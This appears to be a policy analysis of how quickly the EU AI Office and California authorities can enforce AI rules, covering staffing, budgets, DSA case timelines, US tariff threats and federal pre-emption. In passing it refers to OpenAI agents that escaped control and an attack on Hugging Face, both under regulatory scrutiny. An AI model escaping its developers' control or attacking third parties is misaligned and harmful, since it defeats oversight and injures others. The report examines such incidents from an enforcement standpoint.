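The times for an urgent restriction are assumptions. The fast estimate for a fine assumes six months of investigation, the minimum three weeks for the provider's reply and 12 weeks for the decision. The slow estimate matches the time the Commission took to fine X under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

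AI companies work faster than this. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that month in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that pace, a company would release eight models in the fast case and 33 in the slow one. By the time the Commission ordered a filter, most customers might be using a different model.

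The problem is somewhat less serious than the comparison suggests, because several releases can come from one pre-training run. The Commission's guidelines treat those releases as versions of the same model, so evidence about one version remains relevant to the next. A filter built for one version may also work on its successors. A model from a new run is more difficult, because the AI Office might have to repeat much of the evaluation. It could shorten the third step in every later case by agreeing in advance with each large provider on how evaluators will get access.

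### The AI Office's staff and money

Counts of the AI Office's staff vary with the date and with which units they include.

| When | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Around 85 in the whole office, about 30 of them implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| First half of 2026 | More than 140 in the whole office, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models | The Next Web |
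| Late July 2026 | 71 in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together | Politis |

The first count comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), in which Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 people to implement the Act. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* takes the second from a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen. The office thus grew by about two-thirds in a year and a half. The difference between 36 and "over 40" may reflect departures or a different way of counting, and it hardly matters for the workload.

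Pour Demain, one of the nonprofits behind the open letter on enforcement, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Even if all 71 people in the two units worked only on this, the Commission would need to more than double their number to meet that recommendation. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 positions in those units during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111.

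If half of the unit's 36 people work on evaluations, and each evaluation takes six people four months, the unit can run three at a time, or roughly nine a year. The other half would have to read the answers from more than 30 companies, follow up incidents and prepare any formal cases. Nine evaluations a year would be respectable if the AI Office chose the models well, but they wouldn't cover every important release.

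In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission that the office's resources didn't match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). One of them, Voss, has since said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

Virkkunen said most staff in the AI Office's safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser. Outside experts can also carry out evaluations, but officials still have to choose the experts, define the questions and defend the results. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found that the technical expertise for enforcement was still being built.

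Money is part of the difficulty. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million with which Britain's AI Security Institute began. The institute could also avoid much of the usual government bureaucracy when it was set up. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The two bodies aren't fully comparable, because the institute mainly does research and testing and can't fine anyone, but both compete with AI companies for the same few specialists.

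### The extra work from the 2026 amendments

The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office more companies' products to supervise in the same week that the office's powers over models began. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the Omnibus's publication to 24 July. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, and Digital Policy Alert records that the office's new responsibilities began on 2 August.

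The office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems used in law enforcement, border management and courts, and some used by banks.

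When the European Commission proposed these changes in November 2025, it estimated that the new work would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. It would have moved 15 of them from existing jobs and added 38. The Commission budgeted about €11.9 million for 2026 and 2027 and warned that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision".

In July 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The matching number suggests that these are the 38 posts in the proposal. If so, the Commission requested them for supervising AI systems and an EU testing programme, not for supervising models. The people who question OpenAI about its escaped agents might then get little help from them, and could even lose colleagues to the new tasks. Politis also describes contract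 jobs that the Commission had only just advertised, so the posts aren't an existing team.

Two things soften this. The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so much of the new work won't arrive until then. And an official who tests ChatGPT learns something about the model it runs on. CADE reports that the AI Office can now inspect premises and impose periodic penalty payments. These powers probably apply only to AI systems, because the proposal tied the new enforcement tasks to those systems, but they could give the office another way to put pressure on a company that makes both systems and models.

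### Resources in California

Much less is known about what California spends on SB 53. The law creates no dedicated enforcement office and appropriated no money for Cal OES or the Attorney General. New York, by contrast, is setting up an office for frontier developers within its Department of Financial Services.

Cal OES needs relatively few people for its duties under SB 53, but they must understand a developer's report well enough to notice what is missing. The agency works mostly on fires, earthquakes and other emergencies. Its cybersecurity centre is the natural place for the expertise to assess these reports, but SB 53 also covers risks other than hacking. A specialist in computer intrusions may not be able to judge a developer's tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

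The Attorney General has many more lawyers, in a department of several thousand employees, but they handle everything from criminal appeals to consumer fraud. A lack of lawyers doesn't seem to have delayed the suit against OpenAI, which followed his subpoena within seven weeks. To prove its case, the state will need people who can read agent transcripts and explain them to a judge. It can hire them as expert witnesses, which works for one large lawsuit but doesn't give the state permanent staff who follow the technology.

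### How long Digital Services Act cases have taken

The DSA is the best precedent for how quickly the AI Office might act, because the Commission enforces it directly against very large platforms and follows similar steps. The dates below are from the Commission's announcements.

| Case | Opened | Days to preliminary findings | Days to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 207 | 718 (€120 million fine) |
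| TikTok's advertising records | 19 February 2024 | 451 | 655 (binding commitments) |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 461 | 461 (binding commitments on some points) |
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None issued | 105 (binding commitments) |

Temu, an online marketplace, received preliminary findings 270 days after its case opened, and Meta received them after 542 days. The median for the five cases that reached this stage is 451 days, or about 15 months. The fine against X covered only part of the case, and the investigation into illegal content on the platform was still open when the Commission imposed it. TikTok Lite is a poor guide to most AI cases because the company could simply drop the scheme.

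So far the AI Office has kept pace with this precedent. The DSA's duties for the first very large platforms began in late August 2023. The Commission sent X a formal information request after 48 days and opened its first case, against X, after 115. Under the AI Act, the AI Office sent its first requests after 22 days. By 5 December 2026, 125 days had passed without a formal case. If the Commission opened one in mid-January 2027 and each stage took as long as in the case against X, preliminary findings would follow in August 2027 and a fine at the beginning of 2029.

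An AI case might go more slowly. Christoph notes that the DSA team had a larger staff and years of experience with competition law. Anyone could also check from outside whether X's advertising database worked, while most of the evidence about an escaped agent is on the developer's servers. But the Commission now has practice. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that it opened a second DSA investigation of X in January 2026, after X's AI tool Grok had produced manipulated sexual images. The images had caused an outcry only weeks earlier.

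### Tariff threats

Most of the companies the AI Office supervises are American, and President Trump has objected to European fines on American technology companies. In July 2026, after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. A tariff on European cars could cost the EU far more than any fine on an AI company would bring in.

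The best evidence that such threats affect enforcement comes from an earlier Google case. The Commission planned to fine the company on 1 September 2025 over its advertising business, but news reports said that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected while a deal on car tariffs was unfinished. The Commission imposed the fine of €2.95 billion on 5 September. Trade pressure therefore seems to have delayed the fine by four days but did not prevent it. Nobody outside the Commission can say whether the pressure made the fine smaller.

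The evidence is weaker for the AI Act. According to the New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided by late September whether to step up AI regulation, partly because of the possible geopolitical repercussions. That decision concerns new rules more than the enforcement of existing ones. The newspaper also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The Commission's official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules were that technical standards were missing and national authorities weren't ready. Both problems were real, and the lawmakers didn't change the starting date for powers over models.

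There is no public evidence that American pressure has changed a decision about a particular AI model, but a decision not to open a case usually leaves no public trace. Staffing is another explanation for the slow progress since August, because a small unit had to question dozens of companies while several incidents were still coming to light. That explanation will be much less convincing if the Commission eventually gathers strong evidence against an American company and still does nothing.

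The Commission also faces pressure from nonprofits and members of the European Parliament to be tougher. Uuk reports that the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement. The tariff threat remains, since a president can impose many tariffs without a new vote in Congress.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

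SB 53 faces a different danger, federal pre-emption. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

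Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had such laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

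As of early December 2026, SB 53 was still in force, and there were no public reports of a federal statute or court ruling displacing it. The new Congress, which meets in January, looks less likely than the current one to ban state AI laws without putting federal safety rules in their place.

A lawsuit against SB 53 could make two main arguments. The first is that California burdens trade between states by regulating companies nationwide. This would be difficult to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on how out-of-state farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state. The stronger argument is that forcing a company to publish its views on catastrophic risk violates its freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of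 content. California would reply that SB 53 mostly requires facts about tests and procedures, which courts let governments demand more freely.

Pre-emption wouldn't necessarily end the suit against OpenAI. The 2025 ban made an exception for laws that apply generally, and the suit relies on two such laws. A future ban could be worded more broadly, but Congress would have trouble exempting AI companies from ordinary consumer law without also protecting plain fraud.

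The federal threats haven't visibly deterred the states. New York adopted the final version of its AI law in March 2026, three months after the executive order, and California sued OpenAI in November. Lobbying within California has worked much more clearly, since the legislature weakened SB 53 in response to objections before the order was issued.

### Do strong powers work without being used?

Some of this worry about speed would be misplaced if companies changed their behaviour just because the powers exist. On this view, a company that expects an evaluation will improve its model beforehand, so the AI Office shouldn't be judged by its number of formal cases.

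Some evidence supports this. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos, the two companies gave early notice of their summer incidents, and TikTok suspended its rewards scheme, all without a formal order. Christoph argues more generally that platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission open cases, though he gives no data on what they changed.

Each example has other possible explanations. Anthropic also wanted good relations with European governments and customers. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack on Hugging Face secret, since the victim had already published a statement. The TikTok case and Christoph's argument concern powers the Commission had started to use, so they support early action more than restraint.

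Some companies still hadn't published a summary of their training data when the first formal requests went out, so the existence of the powers alone hadn't made them comply.

These summaries offer a fairly good way to measure the effect, because anyone can count them and the duty to publish them began a year before the Commission could fine anybody. A researcher could compare how many providers complied before the powers began, in the three weeks between that date and the first formal requests, and after those requests. A jump during the three weeks would suggest that the powers had an effect before the Commission used them, while a later jump would suggest that the Commission had to use them. The researcher would have to leave out older models, since their providers have until August 2027. Safety practices are harder to count, but the AI Office could use the answers to the August questions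 as a starting point and ask the same companies the same questions a year later.
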